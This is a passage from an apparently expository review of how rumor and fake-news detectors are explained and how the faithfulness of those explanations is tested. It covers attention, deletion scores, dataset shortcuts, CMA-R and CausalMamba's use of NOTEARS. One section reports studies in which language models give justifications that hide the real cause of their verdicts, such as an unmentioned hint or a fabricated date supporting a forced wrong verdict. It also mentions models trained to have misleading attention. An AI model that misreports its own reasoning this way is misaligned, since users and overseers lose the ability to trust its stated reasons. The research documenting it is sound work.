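These explanations show only why the detector gave its verdict, and that verdict was often wrong. The three detectors were about 42% accurate on PHEME, where Chin and Lee tested them on events that were not in the training data. The method also treats the shape of the tree as fixed and doesn't score the links between posts, so if the detector reacted to who replied to whom, the reader would still see only highlighted words.

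### Showing similar past rumors

In *Model-Agnostic and Diverse Explanations for Streaming Rumour Graphs*, Nguyen, Phan and colleagues (2022) explained a detected rumor by showing similar earlier ones. They represented each rumor as a graph of users, tweets, hashtags and links, with details such as follower counts and the time between posts. In one example, a user with 10,000 followers posts a link to a year-old article, and someone who became the user's friend a day earlier quickly retweets it. Seeing past rumors with the same pattern would help a reader notice it.

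The simplest of their similarity measures counts what two graphs have in common. If five items and five connections match, while two items and four connections differ, the similarity is $(5+5)/(5+5+2+4) = 0.625$. But showing only the closest matches could mean showing nearly the same rumor several times, so the method also penalizes similarity among the examples. For a set of examples $S$ and a new rumor $q$, one version of the score is

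$$\mu(S) = 2\sum_{s \in S} \text{sim}(s,q) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{s \in S}\sum_{s' \neq s} \text{sim}(s,s')$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Take $\lambda = 1$ and two past rumors that each have a similarity of 0.625 to the new one but are identical to each other. The pair scores 2(1.25) − 2(1) = 0.5. Replacing one of them with a less similar rumor, at 0.273, that has a similarity of only 0.467 to the remaining example gives 2(0.898) − 2(0.467) ≈ 0.86. The more varied pair wins. (Nguyen and colleagues' own worked example multiplies the similarities in the penalty instead of adding them, which changes the scores but not the winner.) Because comparing graphs is slow, a neural network first compresses each one into a short vector, and the system can then produce an explanation in under a second.

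This method doesn't examine how the detector works, so it can be used with any detector but can't establish why the detector flagged the rumor. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the detector may have used different reasoning for two rumors that look alike. The examples also don't show that the claim is false.

Past cases could help a reader decide whether to believe the detector if each one showed the detector's verdict and whether the post turned out to be true. If seven of ten similar posts had turned out to be true, a reader would treat a "false" verdict with caution. But the examples in this system are rumors that a detector flagged earlier, so posts it flagged by mistake could be used to support another wrong verdict.

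### Stating what would have to be true

A counterfactual explanation describes how things would have to differ for the outcome to change. Researchers explaining a model usually look for the smallest change to its input that would change the verdict. For the three-word Eastbrook detector, the explanation could be "the verdict would have been 'true' without the word 'tap'."

Dai, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Ask to Know More*, used the term for something else. Their system starts with a claim already known to be false and a passage of evidence that refutes it, and produces a sentence saying what would have made the claim correct. It works in four steps:

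1. Pick up to ten keywords from the claim and generate a question about each.
2. Answer the questions using the evidence.
3. Run a separate model that judges whether two texts contradict each other, and keep the answer that contradicts the claim most.
4. Put the answer into a template: "If we were to say … instead of …, the claim would be correct."

For the Eastbrook claim, the result might be "If we were to say 'the water samples came back clean' instead of 'the fire got into the supply', the claim would be correct." This explains why the claim is false, but it can't explain a detector's verdict because the process doesn't use a detector.

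An explanation's value depends on the evidence behind it. In one example from Dai and colleagues, the system corrects the claim that Black Panther is exclusively a comic book by stating that it is "an upcoming American superhero film". The film came out in 2018, so the correction was four years out of date when the paper appeared. Dai and colleagues checked 500 explanations by hand and judged 70% of them valid. Most of the failures came from the system, and the rest from wrong labels or insufficient evidence in the dataset.

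Dai and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to choose the best of three explanations for each false claim. The crowdworkers chose the counterfactual 44% of the time, and two kinds of evidence summary 28% and 27% of the time. The figure for the counterfactual was still 44% when the researchers left out the claims for which their system had made errors. They take this as a sign that the format is robust to errors. It could equally mean that readers liked faulty explanations about as much as valid ones, which would be worrying.

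### Retrieving evidence and writing a justification

Many current systems search for evidence and have a language model judge the claim and write the explanation. Sallami and Aïmeur built a browser extension called Aletheia that works this way. A user enters a claim, and the system proceeds as follows:

1. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, extracts the main factual claim and writes a search query.
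2. A Google search returns ten results, and the system discards any from a list of 1,044 unreliable sites.
3. A language model labels each remaining result as supporting the claim, refuting it or unrelated to it.
4. A separate request to GPT-4 combines these labels into a verdict of "real", "fake" or "not enough information", with a confidence score from 0 to 100.
5. The system generates a written explanation from the labels and the retrieved passages.
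6. If there is not enough information or the confidence score is below 50, the system rewrites the query and searches again, for up to three rounds in total.

After 8 to 17 seconds, the user sees the verdict and a paragraph summarizing the evidence. For the Eastbrook post, the paragraph might cite the utility's notice about clean samples. But an hour after the fire, the search might find only other residents repeating the warning, and the right verdict would then be "not enough information."

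Sallami and Aïmeur tested the system on two sets of political claims. They report F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of fake claims a system catches with the share of its "fake" verdicts that are correct. On PolitiFact claims, F1 for fake claims was 0.83 with the search and 0.55 without it. The system caught 83% of the fake claims with GPT-4 and 59% with the older GPT-3.5. More recent models would probably do better. However, professional fact-checkers had already judged the claims in these tests, so a live search could have returned their published findings. The scores may overstate how well the system would do on new rumors.

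The system generates the written paragraph separately from the request that sets the verdict, so the paragraph mainly explains why the claim is true or false. The labels on the search results are closer to a record of the process, and a reader who could see them could check whether a source refutes the claim. In a survey, 250 people gave an average rating of 4.1 out of 5 to the statement that the extension's explanations helped them understand why a news item was flagged. This rating measures only satisfaction, and most participants had presumably never used the extension before watching a video about it.

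The simplest approach gives a language model the claim and the evidence and asks for a verdict and an explanation. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) studies this approach and runs each request three times, because the output can vary even when the input is identical. A reader who sees only one run gets a verdict with a confident-looking explanation, but cannot tell whether another run would have produced the opposite verdict.

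*A Graph-Enhanced Defense Framework for Explainable Fake News Detection with LLM* (2026) describes a system that generates explanations before it reaches a verdict. The system breaks a claim into smaller claims and retrieves evidence for each. A language model then writes one explanation arguing that the claim is true and another arguing that it is false, and the system uses both to reach its verdict. Ideally, the better-supported explanation determines the verdict, but a well-written explanation for the wrong side could sway it instead.

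A few systems also explain how certain their verdicts are. In *Show me the evidence*, participants could open two excerpts of evidence, which sometimes disagreed, and read which parts raised or lowered the system's certainty. For the Eastbrook post, such an explanation might point out that the utility reported clean samples but took them before the fire was out. This would give readers a specific reason to doubt the verdict and something to check. Participants also saw a certainty score, but a score of 90% is informative only if verdicts with that score are right about 90% of the time.

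## Do the explanations show what the detector relied on?

Nobody can tell why a large neural network reached a verdict by looking at the numbers inside it, so researchers test an explanation's faithfulness by experiment. They change the post or the detector and check whether the verdict and the explanation respond as they should if the explanation is accurate.

### Deleting the highlighted words

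If a detector relied on certain words, deleting them should make it less confident. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned this idea into a score called comprehensiveness:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

Here $m(x)_j$ is the probability that the model gives its verdict $j$ on the full text $x$, $r$ is the set of highlighted words, and $x \setminus r$ is the text without them. Their other score, sufficiency, keeps only the highlighted words:

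$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

As *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) explains, a faithful highlight should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. (The second name is confusing, because a lower score means that the words come closer to being sufficient.)

The simple detector scored the Eastbrook post on the words "tap", "water" and "fire" and gave "false" a probability of 73%. Three possible highlights score as follows.

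| Highlighted words | "False" without them | Comprehensiveness | "False" with only them | Sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| tap | 45% | 0.28 | 67% | 0.06 |
| tap, water | 27% | 0.46 | 82% | −0.09 |
| fire | 82% | −0.09 | 27% | 0.46 |

"Fire" does badly on both scores, as it should, because it counted against the verdict. Highlighting all three words would give a sufficiency of exactly 0 without showing which words mattered, so only highlights of similar length can be compared fairly. A highlight should at least score better than words picked at random, the baseline in *Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations* (2021).

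Deletion tests can also give a faithful highlight a low score. Suppose a detector calls a post false if it contains either "tap water" or "supply". Deleting one doesn't change the detector's output while the other remains, so a highlight on "tap water" alone gets a comprehensiveness of zero. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, acknowledge the same limitation in tests that insert one word at a time. A propagation tree with hundreds of replies probably contains many such duplicates, which may be one reason deleting the highest-scoring tokens changed so few verdicts in some of Chin and Lee's tests. Their method also uses deletion to decide which words to highlight, so a deletion test favors it.

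Deleting words also leaves broken text, such as "Don't drink the, the got into the supply". The detector may change its verdict because such text is unlike its training data, rather than because it relied on the missing words. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, some researchers now alter the numbers that represent a word instead of removing the word.

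Herrewijnen and colleagues conclude that deletion tests are unreliable for large language models, because these models may keep predicting a text's sentiment after every emotional word has been removed, and removing a comma can change their output. That seems right for a single run, but they also recognize that if a model repeatedly gives the same verdict after its supposed reasons are deleted, that is still evidence against the explanation.

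Another check changes the detector instead of the post. The researcher replaces the numbers the network learned in training with random ones and generates the explanation again. The detector can no longer identify rumors, so the explanation should change. If "tap water" stays highlighted, the explanation method is responding to the text alone, perhaps by highlighting any unusual noun. A method can pass this test and still be wrong about the original detector, so the test is mainly useful for ruling methods out.

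### The dispute over attention

Attention weights may not faithfully show what a detector relied on, even though they are part of its calculation. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance, one based on gradients and one on deleting the word. Attention agreed only weakly with these measures, although the two measures agreed well with each other.

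Jain and Wallace then looked for different weights that would leave the output almost unchanged. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), they shuffled the original weights and also searched for weights as far from them as possible. They often found weights that left the output almost unchanged, even when the original weights were heavily concentrated on one word.

For example, suppose the Eastbrook post has three replies. The detector gives "Source?" and "Who told you this?" a value of 2 each, where positive numbers favor "false", and gives "Mine runs brown" a value of −1. With attention weights of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, in that order, the total is 1.4 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.4. Swapping the weights of the two questions also gives 1.4, so the verdict is the same, but the reader sees a different reply highlighted. Jain and Wallace concluded that a heatmap attributing the verdict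 to one feature would be misleading in such cases.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that this experiment detached the weights from the part of the network that computes them. A real detector calculates its weights from the text by a procedure it learned in training, whereas Jain and Wallace searched for new weights separately for each text. Perhaps no trained detector would ever produce the swapped weights in the Eastbrook example. Even if another set of weights would have led to the same verdict, the detector still used the original set.

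In 2020, Pruthi and colleagues weakened this defense by training models whose attention weights mislead people. These models computed their own weights, so the objection about detached weights doesn't apply to them. DeYoung and colleagues cite the work as showing that a model can easily learn weights that mislead people. They suggest that attention is unreliable because the network combines information from different words before it applies the weights. By then, the vector for "the" may carry information about "tap water" beside it, so a detector could put all its attention on "the" while still relying on "tap water".

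Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that Jain and Wallace had not ruled out attention as an explanation, but nobody has shown that attention is faithful in general, and DeYoung and colleagues state that it isn't. Developers who present attention weights as explanations therefore have to test them on their own detector. Tian and colleagues did this on PHEME with a causal method that the next section describes.

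One alternative is "hard" attention, where one component picks out a few snippets and passes only those to the classifier. DeYoung and colleagues call this faithful by construction, since the classifier can't use text it never receives. But the first component processes the whole post, and the method doesn't show why it picked those snippets.

Rumor researchers don't always run such tests. *RumorGuard* (Xia and Jia, 2026) describes a detector that scores each post in the propagation tree and multiplies the post's vector by that score, much as attention does. To show that the detector is interpretable, the paper presents one false rumor from the Chinese platform Weibo, where the three highest-scoring replies exposed the claim as false. This is evidence that the explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show that the detector relied on those replies. The detector copies information from the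 source post into every reply's vector before it applies the scores, so a reply's high score may reflect the wording of the source post. Deleting the three replies and running the detector again would have been a better test.

### Shortcuts in the data

Xia and Jia report 88.3% accuracy on Twitter15, about half a percentage point above the best earlier detector in their comparison. They split the posts at random, although their paper came out in November 2026, four years after Wu and Hooi showed how misleading scores from random splits can be.

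In *It's about Time*, Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras (2023) measured the problem by training detectors on earlier posts and testing them on later ones. Each post had one of two labels, so guessing would score about 50%. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over both labels, for a detector built on BERT, an early language model.

| Dataset | Random split | Split by date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Twitter15 | 87.9% | 52.9% |
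| Twitter16 | 91.5% | 47.2% |
| PHEME | 84.8% | 73.7% |
| Weibo | 91.2% | 87.5% |

The fall is partly because random splits put near-copies of the same post in both the training and test sets. In the random split of Twitter15, 35 of the 149 test posts closely matched a training post, and the detector got all 35 right. The split by date had only three such posts. The fall was much smaller on PHEME and Weibo, which are larger datasets.

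A classifier can sometimes predict a post's label from its date alone. Mu and colleagues found that in Twitter16 and Weibo, the two labels cover periods that don't overlap, so they had to sort each label by date separately to have both in the training and test sets. In *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on only the first three digits of each tweet's ID, which roughly indicate when it was posted. Its F1 score was over 80% on both Twitter15 and Twitter16. GPT-4, which read the claims but had no training on these datasets, scored 66.5% and 55.8%.

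A detector can also use how a post spreads as a shortcut. Twitter15 and Twitter16 combine several collections of posts to balance the labels. Wu and Hooi found that every Twitter16 post from one of these collections was labeled "true", and that those posts spread unusually fast and drew fewer responses. A detector could learn from this to label fast-spreading posts "true". An explanation that pointed to the speed of spread would be faithful to the detector, but a reader might mistake a pattern in the dataset for a discovery about rumors.

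Wu and Hooi also found that for most accounts in Twitter15, all posts have the same label. They used this pattern to build a detector that learns each account's style, and it beat its best competitors on unseen events by about 14% on average. People also consider who is speaking, so it would be too strict to call every use of the account a shortcut. But an account's record is evidence about the poster, and it would count against a true warning from someone who usually posts hoaxes. Readers can allow for this only if the explanation names the account as a reason.

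The comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests don't penalize shortcuts. If a detector bases its verdict on the name "paul walker", deleting the name will sharply lower the verdict's probability, and an explanation that highlights it will score very well. This is appropriate, because the tests measure whether the explanation is accurate, not whether the detector's reasons are good. The highlighted name would still help an engineer find the fault in the data, whereas a fluent paragraph about the actor's death would hide it.

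However, a faithful highlight exposes a shortcut only if someone recognizes it as one. In TruthSeeker2023, another Twitter dataset, Thibault and colleagues found that "vaccines" and "pfizer" always appeared with the label "false", while "marijuana" and "wealth" always appeared with "true". A highlight on "pfizer" in a vaccine rumor looks reasonable. A detector that has learned to recognize when a post was written might rely on dozens of words that each give a small hint of the date, and no single highlight would look strange. So engineers need tests on new events and later dates as well as faithful explanations.

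Some claims don't contain enough information to justify a verdict. Thibault and colleagues asked eight experts whether they could judge sample claims from 29 datasets, and all eight found at least half impossible to judge without searching for more information. Their example is "The senator said the earth is flat", which nobody can check without knowing which senator. A detector that reads only the claim may still label such a claim correctly, by luck or through a shortcut, but a paragraph of sensible reasons for that verdict is almost certainly unfaithful.

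### When a language model justifies its own verdict

A written justification is harder to test than a highlight because it isn't part of the input, so there is nothing to delete. Researchers instead add something to the input and check whether the justification mentions it. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) sets influence $I$ to 1 if the addition changes the model's decision and to 0 otherwise, and sets mention $M$ to 1 if the explanation cites the addition. The score is the correlation between them over a whole dataset:

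$$\text{Phi-CCT} = \text{Corr}(I, M)$$

Suppose a researcher adds the word "reportedly" to 100 posts and the model's verdict changes for 20 of them. The word appears in 15 of the explanations for those 20 posts and in 8 of the explanations for the other 80. The correlation between a changed verdict and a mention of the word is about 0.62, where 1 would be perfect. A model can't score well by mentioning every word in the post, because its explanations would then include the added word just as often when it made no difference.

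A related test checks whether a model's written reasoning mentions a hint it was given. In an example from *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a model is told that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switches to A without mentioning the professor, its reasoning is usually counted as unfaithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, tested on 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A fact-checking model that behaved the same way might copy its verdict from a published fact-check and then give other reasons for it.

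These figures depend partly on how faithfulness is measured. *Lie to Me* also reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave faithfulness rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. An explanation may leave out a real influence because it is short. But leaving out the decisive influence is a serious fault for a reader trying to judge a verdict, whatever the cause.

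Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten models to classify a text, change it just enough to reverse their own answer, and then classify the edited version. They counted an edit as a faithful explanation if the answer did reverse. The models worked on movie reviews and on whether one sentence follows from another, and the success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. When the models were asked to identify the key reasons before editing, their edits matched human-marked evidence better but reversed the answer less often.

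This test would be easier to pass in fact-checking. Changing "the fire got into the supply" to "the fire did not get into the supply" should reverse the verdict of any competent fact-checker, whatever it relied on for the original claim.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides the most favorable evidence. It tested whether a model's explanations helped other models predict its behavior. The explanations raised prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, so they do carry information about how the models decide. But even for the best models, they corrected only about a third of the wrong predictions, and larger proprietary models showed no clear advantage.

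Devasier (2026) ran the most direct test for fact-checking in *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, giving 500 real-world claims, with evidence, to the language model LLaDA-8B. The model starts with blanks and fills them in any order, so researchers can see when the verdict appears. It appeared within the first few steps, even when the instructions asked for the justification first. Most of the justification therefore came too late to have produced the verdict.

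Devasier then filled in the wrong verdict and had the model write the justification. In 44% of cases the justification contradicted the wrong verdict and supported the right one, but in 56% it supported the wrong one. One true claim was that Amy Coney Barrett was confirmed to the Supreme Court on October 26, 2020. Given the verdict "false", the model wrote that the date was September 26, although the evidence contained no dates.

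The justification could affect the verdict when it came first. LLaDA chose the right verdict 57.3% of the time when given faulty justifications, compared with 97.1% when given justifications written by people. Forcing it to write 90% of its own justification before giving a verdict would have brought the stated reasons closer to the real cause of the verdict, but it reduced accuracy from 86.2% to 71.9%. LLaDA is a small and unusual model, and Devasier limited its answers to 64 tokens, so the effect may be larger or smaller in the models that most fact-checking systems use.

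Other work on fake news relies on weaker evidence. *Agentic Multi-Persona Framework for Evidence-Aware Fake News Detection* (2025) reports positive scores for how well a detector's justifications align with its predictions, and calls this alignment faithful. But alignment doesn't show what the detector relied on. The Eastbrook paragraph about clean water samples aligns perfectly with the verdict "false", even though it played no part in producing that verdict.

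A more promising approach is to tie the justification to a separate measurement of what influenced the model's prediction. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes a fact-checking method that first finds influential pairs of phrases, such as one in the claim and one in the evidence that contradicts it, and then steers the language model to mention them when it explains its uncertainty. These explanations were more faithful on a version of the insertion test, and people generally found them more helpful. The same thesis warns against relying on any one test, because training a model to do better on one measure of faithfulness did not consistently improve its results on the others.

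## What does a causal explanation of a rumor verdict establish?

Researchers who call an explanation causal may mean any of three things. In the Eastbrook case, they could mean that a reply caused the detector to label the tap-water post false, that a reply caused the rumor to spread, or that some feature of the post makes its claim false. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

| Claim | What a researcher would have to change | What they would have to measure |
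| --- | --- | --- |
| This reply caused the verdict | The posts that the detector receives | The detector's output |
| This reply caused the rumor to spread | Whether people see the reply | How many people share the rumor |
| This feature makes claims false | The feature, leaving everything else alone | Whether the claim is true |

Anyone with a copy of a detector can test a causal claim about it by changing its input and running it again. Testing a claim about how posts affect people usually takes a platform's help, because the experimenter has to change what people see. It is often unclear what experiment could test a claim about what makes posts false.

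### Finding the posts that changed the verdict

CMA-R, a method by Tian and colleagues, explains the detector's verdict. It adapts causal mediation analysis, which medical researchers use to measure how much of a treatment's effect works through an intermediate step. For example, a drug might prevent strokes partly by lowering blood pressure. In CMA-R, the treatment is hiding a post from the detector, and the outcome is the detector's probabilities for "true", "false" and "unverified". The intermediate steps are neurons, the units that make up the detector's neural network.

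The total effect of a post is

$$\text{TE} = D\big(y_{\text{null}}(x),\; y_{\text{mask-text}}(x)\big)$$

where $x$ is the full set of posts, $y_{\text{null}}(x)$ is the detector's output for all of them, and $y_{\text{mask-text}}(x)$ is its output with one post hidden. $D$ measures how far apart the two outputs are. Tian and colleagues use two versions of $D$. One adds up the changes in the three probabilities and halves the total, and the other takes the largest ratio by which any of the probabilities changed:

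$$T_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y |p_y - q_y|, \qquad T_2 = \max_y \max\!\left(\frac{p_y}{q_y}, \frac{q_y}{p_y}\right)$$

Suppose a detector reads several posts about the Eastbrook water. It assigns label $y$ probability $p_y$ before we hide one of the posts and $q_y$ after.

| Hidden post | "False" | "Unverified" | "True" | $T_1$ | $T_2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 70% | 20% | 10% | | |
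| The utility's notice | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.30 | 2 |
| "Mine runs brown" | 75% | 23% | 2% | 0.08 | 5 |

The two measures differ on which post mattered more. CMA-R ranks the posts on each measure and adds the ranks, which gives a tie here. Neither measure records whether a post counted for or against the verdict, so a reader who saw only the ranking couldn't tell that the notice supported "false" while "Mine runs brown" counted against it.

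The indirect effect shows which parts of the network carried a post's influence:

$$\text{IE} = D\big(y_{\text{null}}(x),\; y_{\text{replace-neuron}}(x)\big)$$

To calculate it, the researcher runs the detector with the post hidden and saves the values of its neurons, then runs it on the full set of posts but overwrites some neurons with the saved values. If the output barely changes, those neurons carried little of the post's influence. Tian and colleagues did this separately for each word's neurons in each layer, then combined the results to rank the words.

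Both calculations involve real interventions. If the output changes when CMA-R hides a post, that post made a difference to that detector. LIME is causal in the same sense, because it removes words and reruns the model.

### What agreement with journalists can show

To evaluate CMA-R, Tian and colleagues used 46 stories from PHEME in which journalists had marked the tweet that settled whether the rumor was true. Each story had about 20 source tweets, so a random choice would be right about 5% of the time. For DUCK, the most accurate of the three detectors the researchers tested, the table shows how often each method's top-ranked tweet matched the one the journalists had marked.

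| Method | Agreement with journalists |
| --- | --- |
| Random choice | 5% |
| LIME | 28% |
| Attention weights | 30% |
| Gradients | 48% |
| CMA-R | 70% |

Tian and colleagues conclude that causal relations explain a detector's decisions better than correlations do. But LIME also intervenes on the input, and it scored no better than attention, which counts against that conclusion. The causal method's advantage may come from details such as hiding whole posts instead of scattered words.

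Using the journalists as a standard has a more basic problem. They judged which tweet settled the story, regardless of how DUCK works, so agreement with them measures an explanation's plausibility, not its faithfulness. If a detector relies on bad reasons, a faithful explanation of its verdict should disagree with the journalists. For example, if a detector relies on the name "paul walker", a faithful explanation would point to the tweets that repeated the name, even if another tweet had confirmed the actor's death.

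The results on DUCK's mistakes show that this worry applies in practice. DUCK labeled 38 of the 46 stories correctly, and CMA-R matched the journalists on 23 of those, or 61%. An overall rate of 70% would require 32 matches, so the other nine would have to come from the eight stories that DUCK got wrong. The published figures are therefore slightly inconsistent, but unless the error is large, CMA-R matched the journalists on nearly every story that DUCK got wrong. Perhaps DUCK relied on the decisive tweet in those stories and misinterpreted it. Either way, a reader who saw that tweet highlighted would have had no warning that the verdict was wrong.

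One pattern counts in favor of CMA-R. Its agreement with the journalists rose from 41% for the least accurate detector to 70% for the most accurate, while attention's agreement stayed between 26% and 30%. A faithful method should produce such a rise if better detectors rely more on decisive tweets, but nobody has shown independently that they do.

The amount of text hidden might also explain some of the agreement. CMA-R hides each source tweet together with all its comments, so hiding a much-discussed tweet removes more text and may change the output more for that reason alone. Decisive tweets may well attract more comments. Tian and colleagues compared CMA-R only with random choice and other explanation methods, without the useful baseline of always choosing the tweet with the most comments.

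Like other deletion tests, CMA-R also creates inputs unlike the detector's training data when it hides posts. In this experiment, even the complete stories differed from that data. Each of DUCK's training examples contained one source tweet with its comments, but Tian and colleagues gave it stories that combined about 20 of these. CMA-R can also miss evidence repeated across several tweets, because it hides only one tweet at a time.

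A better test would use a detector whose verdicts have a known cause. Researchers could add a made-up hashtag to false posts in the training data, train the detector, and confirm that adding the hashtag to new posts changes its verdict. They could then check whether CMA-R ranks the posts with the hashtag first, without having to ask journalists what they found convincing.

### How NOTEARS looks for causes

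Finding out why a rumor spread is harder, because the answer concerns people. Some researchers have tried to use NOTEARS, an algorithm that Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, designed to infer a causal graph from data. Imagine measuring 11 proteins in thousands of cells to work out which proteins affect which. NOTEARS assumes that each variable is a weighted sum of the variables that affect it, plus noise:

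$$X_j = \sum_i w_{ij} X_i + z_j$$

A nonzero weight $w_{ij}$ is an arrow from variable $i$ to variable $j$. The algorithm looks for a set of weights $W$ that predicts the data well with few arrows and has no cycles, meaning that no one can follow the arrows from a variable back to itself. The number of possible graphs without cycles grows so fast that checking them one by one soon becomes hopeless. Zheng and colleagues' innovation was to replace this search with a penalty that ordinary optimization software can handle:

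$$h(W) = \text{tr}\big(e^{W \circ W}\big) - n$$

Here $n$ is the number of variables, $W \circ W$ is $W$ with every entry squared, and the trace, $\text{tr}$, is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. Writing out the exponential shows why the penalty works:

$$h(W) = \text{tr}(W \circ W) + \frac{\text{tr}\big((W \circ W)^2\big)}{2!} + \frac{\text{tr}\big((W \circ W)^3\big)}{3!} + \cdots$$

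The first term adds up arrows from a variable to itself, the second adds up round trips of two steps, the third adds up round trips of three steps, and so on. Squaring the weights prevents positive and negative ones from canceling, so the total is zero exactly when the graph has no cycles. With two variables and a single arrow of weight 0.5 between them, the penalty is 0. Adding an arrow of the same weight in the other direction raises it to about 0.06.

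The theorem guarantees a graph without cycles, but such a graph can still have the wrong arrows. Zheng and colleagues tested NOTEARS on 7,466 measurements of 11 proteins and related molecules, for which biologists agree on a network of 20 arrows. The graph NOTEARS produced had 16 arrows and needed 22 corrections to match the agreed network, while a graph with no arrows would have needed 20.

The directions of the arrows can also depend on the units of measurement. *Unsuitability of NOTEARS for Causal Graph Discovery* (2021) showed that NOTEARS tends to draw arrows toward the variables that vary most, so switching a variable from meters to centimeters can reverse an arrow. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (2021) also found that methods of this type are highly sensitive to rescaling. *Structure Learning with Continuous Optimization* (2023) disputes part of that diagnosis by showing that these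 methods can return a completely wrong graph even when the variances increase in the causal order, a pattern that was supposed to help them.

### The causal graph in CausalMamba

Zhan and Cheng built a NOTEARS-style component into CausalMamba, their detector for Twitter15. The detector turns each tweet in a propagation tree into a hidden state, a vector of 128 numbers. If $H'$ is the matrix with these vectors as its rows and $d$ is their length, the paper defines the causal graph as

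$$W = \frac{H'H'^{\top}}{d}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad W_{ij} = \frac{h_i \cdot h_j}{d}$$

The product $h_i \cdot h_j$ measures how similar two tweets' vectors are, taking the vectors' lengths into account. It is the same in either order, so $W_{ij} = W_{ji}$, and every arrow in the graph has an equally strong arrow running the other way. As the paper defines it, the graph therefore records similarities between tweets and can't show which reply influenced the other.

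CausalMamba also uses the NOTEARS penalty, $\text{tr}(e^{W \circ W}) - n$, to rule out cycles. With this definition of $W$, the penalty can reach zero only if every hidden state is zero. The proof is short:

1. Every entry of $W \circ W$ is a square, so no term in the expanded penalty is negative. The penalty is therefore at least as large as its first term, $\sum_i W_{ii}^2$.
2. Since $W_{ii} = \|h_i\|^2/d$, that first term is $\sum_i \|h_i\|^4/d^2$. It is zero only if every $h_i$ is zero.
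3. If every $h_i$ is zero, then $W = 0$ and $e^{W \circ W}$ is the identity matrix. Its trace is $n$, so the penalty is zero.

For a small example, take two tweets with $h_1 = (1,0)$, $h_2 = (1,1)$ and $d = 2$. Then

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W \circ W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues of $W \circ W$ are about 1.076 and 0.174, so the penalty is $e^{1.076} + e^{0.174} - 2 \approx 2.12$. Much of the penalty comes from the diagonal entries, which are arrows from each tweet to itself. Deleting those arrows would reduce it to about 0.06 but not to zero, because the arrows between the two tweets would still form a cycle, as arrows between different tweets do in any symmetric graph.

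The penalty therefore can't work as intended in CausalMamba. NOTEARS can choose each weight separately, so it can remove a cycle by deleting one arrow. In CausalMamba, the hidden states determine all the weights, so the penalty mostly pushes the hidden states toward zero. The other two parts of the causal training objective, which reward sparse graphs and accurate reconstruction, are also minimized when every hidden state is zero. Only the separate rumor classification objective rewards keeping any information about the tweets.

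These points apply to the printed formulas. The paper gives an address for its code, which may work differently. For example, Zhan and Cheng sort the tweets by time, so the code could keep only the arrows from earlier tweets to later ones. That would remove the cycles, but the arrows' directions would come from the timestamps and their strengths from similarity. Two residents who both repeat what they heard on the radio would still get an arrow between them. The paper also gives the weight of the causal objective as 0.1 in one place and 1.0 in another.

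Even with a different $W$, CausalMamba would lack the data that NOTEARS requires. Zheng and colleagues assume many independent observations of the same variables, like the thousands of measurements of each protein. In CausalMamba the variables are tweets, and each tweet was posted only once. CausalMamba uses the 128 numbers in the hidden state in place of repeated observations, but they are all outputs of one network describing one event.

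Zhan and Cheng simulate an intervention on the graph. They rank the tweets in one rumor with PageRank, an algorithm that scores items by their links, and remove the top three. The graph breaks into disconnected pieces, which they describe as a significant disruption to the flow of information. But they removed the tweets from the model's own graph, and most graphs that depend on a few hubs will break up without them. They don't compare this with removing three tweets at random, or measure how the rumor would have spread without the top three. They state in the introduction that removing top-ranked tweets also changes the predicted outcome, but they report no verdicts after removal in their experiments.

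The three tweets are numbered 39, 322 and 331. Zhan and Cheng describe them as early, but in a list sorted by time, more than 300 posts come before two of them. Those two can't have caused any of the earlier sharing.

Accuracy was 59.7% with the causal component and 64.3% without it. Zhan and Cheng call this a common trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The test set had only about 224 posts, so the gap amounts to roughly ten of them and could be due to chance. The gain in interpretability is less clear, since they didn't test whether the graph was faithful to the verdict and no users saw it.

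### What would show that a post caused the spread

A post can't cause sharing that happened before it, so timestamps can rule out some explanations. But they are poor evidence that one person influenced another, as a Facebook experiment showed. In *The Role of Social Networks in Information Diffusion*, Bakshy, Marlow and colleagues (2012) randomly decided whether users would see links that their friends had shared. The experiment ran for seven weeks in 2010 and included about 253 million people.

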